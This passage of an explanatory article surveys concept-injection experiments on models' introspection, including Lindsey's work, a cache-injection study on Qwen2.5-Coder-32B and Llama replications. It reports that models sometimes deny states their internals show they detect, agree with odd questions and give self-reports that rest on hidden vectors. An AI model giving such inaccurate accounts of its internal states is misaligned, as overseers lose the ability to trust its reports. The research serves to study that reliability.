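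A simpler explanation is that the injection made the sentence seem to be about bread, so "bread" looked like a reasonable response. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection hadn't overwritten the words, but it may have changed what they seemed to mean. On either explanation, the model's statement about its intention depended on vectors that no reader of the conversation could see. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the layers, earlier than in the basic experiment, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

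### A concept hidden in the cache

In Lindsey's basic experiment, the injection continued while the model answered and could have influenced the answer directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Latent Introspection*, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while the software built the cache for the first turn of a conversation, then removed it before asking in a second turn whether the model detected an injected thought. The text of the first turn was fixed, so the model could detect the injection only from the cached states.

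The probability of "yes" to a plain question was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added janus's argument about information flow and the abstract of Lindsey's paper to the prompt, and the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Meaningless text of the same length helped much less, and replacing the concept vector with random noise had almost no effect.

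The logit lens suggests why the plain question fails. With the injection, the signal for "yes" appeared at around layer 48, rose to nearly 100% near layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about the injection was therefore present even when the model denied it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite a result from Uzay Macar and others that may explain the drop. In Gemma 3 27B, removing the directions associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training a model to decline requests may therefore also make it deny such states.

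The document's effect varied greatly between models. The table gives accuracy averaged over conversations with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Question alone | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The Qwen 32B model could also identify the injected concept some of the time. In another test, it chose from a shuffled list of nine concepts, and the researchers read its choice from a late layer with the logit lens. It picked "programming" almost every time that concept was injected, but never picked "cats" or "bread" when those were injected. In the best of 24 prompt conditions, its choices carried 1.66 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept every time.

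This shows that the concept persisted in the cache, but not that the model recognized it as an injection. The model did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as a change to its weights, so it evidently couldn't tell what the researchers had done. Injections also shifted answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points.

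### Conflicting results on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent attempt to repeat Lindsey's basic experiment on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials. Weak injections had no visible effect. Strong injections made the model mention the concept, but in text that had broken down into repetition. The test used only two concepts, and the model's weights were compressed to eight bits. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection at once, named the concept and stayed coherent.

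Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same model with 821 concepts and scored detecting an injection separately from naming the concept. Among coherent replies, Llama reported an injection in up to 31.7% of cases, depending on the layer, and named the right concept in up to 12.9%. For Qwen3-235B the figures were 53.9% and 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Llama did best with injections much earlier in the network than any in the unsuccessful attempt, which may be the main reason the results differed.

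When the models named the wrong concept, their most common guess was "apple", which made up 75% of Qwen's errors and 21% of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words with no clear relation to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it. On this view, correct names come later, as the injected vector pushes the model towards the word.

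Some of the apparent detection also comes from a tendency to agree with strange questions. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection in another model, about which they had no information, as in themselves. Even at a layer where this was rare, Qwen claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands. Qwen reported injections in itself more often than that, so a real effect remains at such layers, but it is smaller than the raw rates suggest.

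According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Shashwat Singh and others found that models that detect injections can't reliably tell them apart from matched changes to the input text. A model may therefore notice something odd in its context without being able to tell whether it is in the words or only in the vectors.
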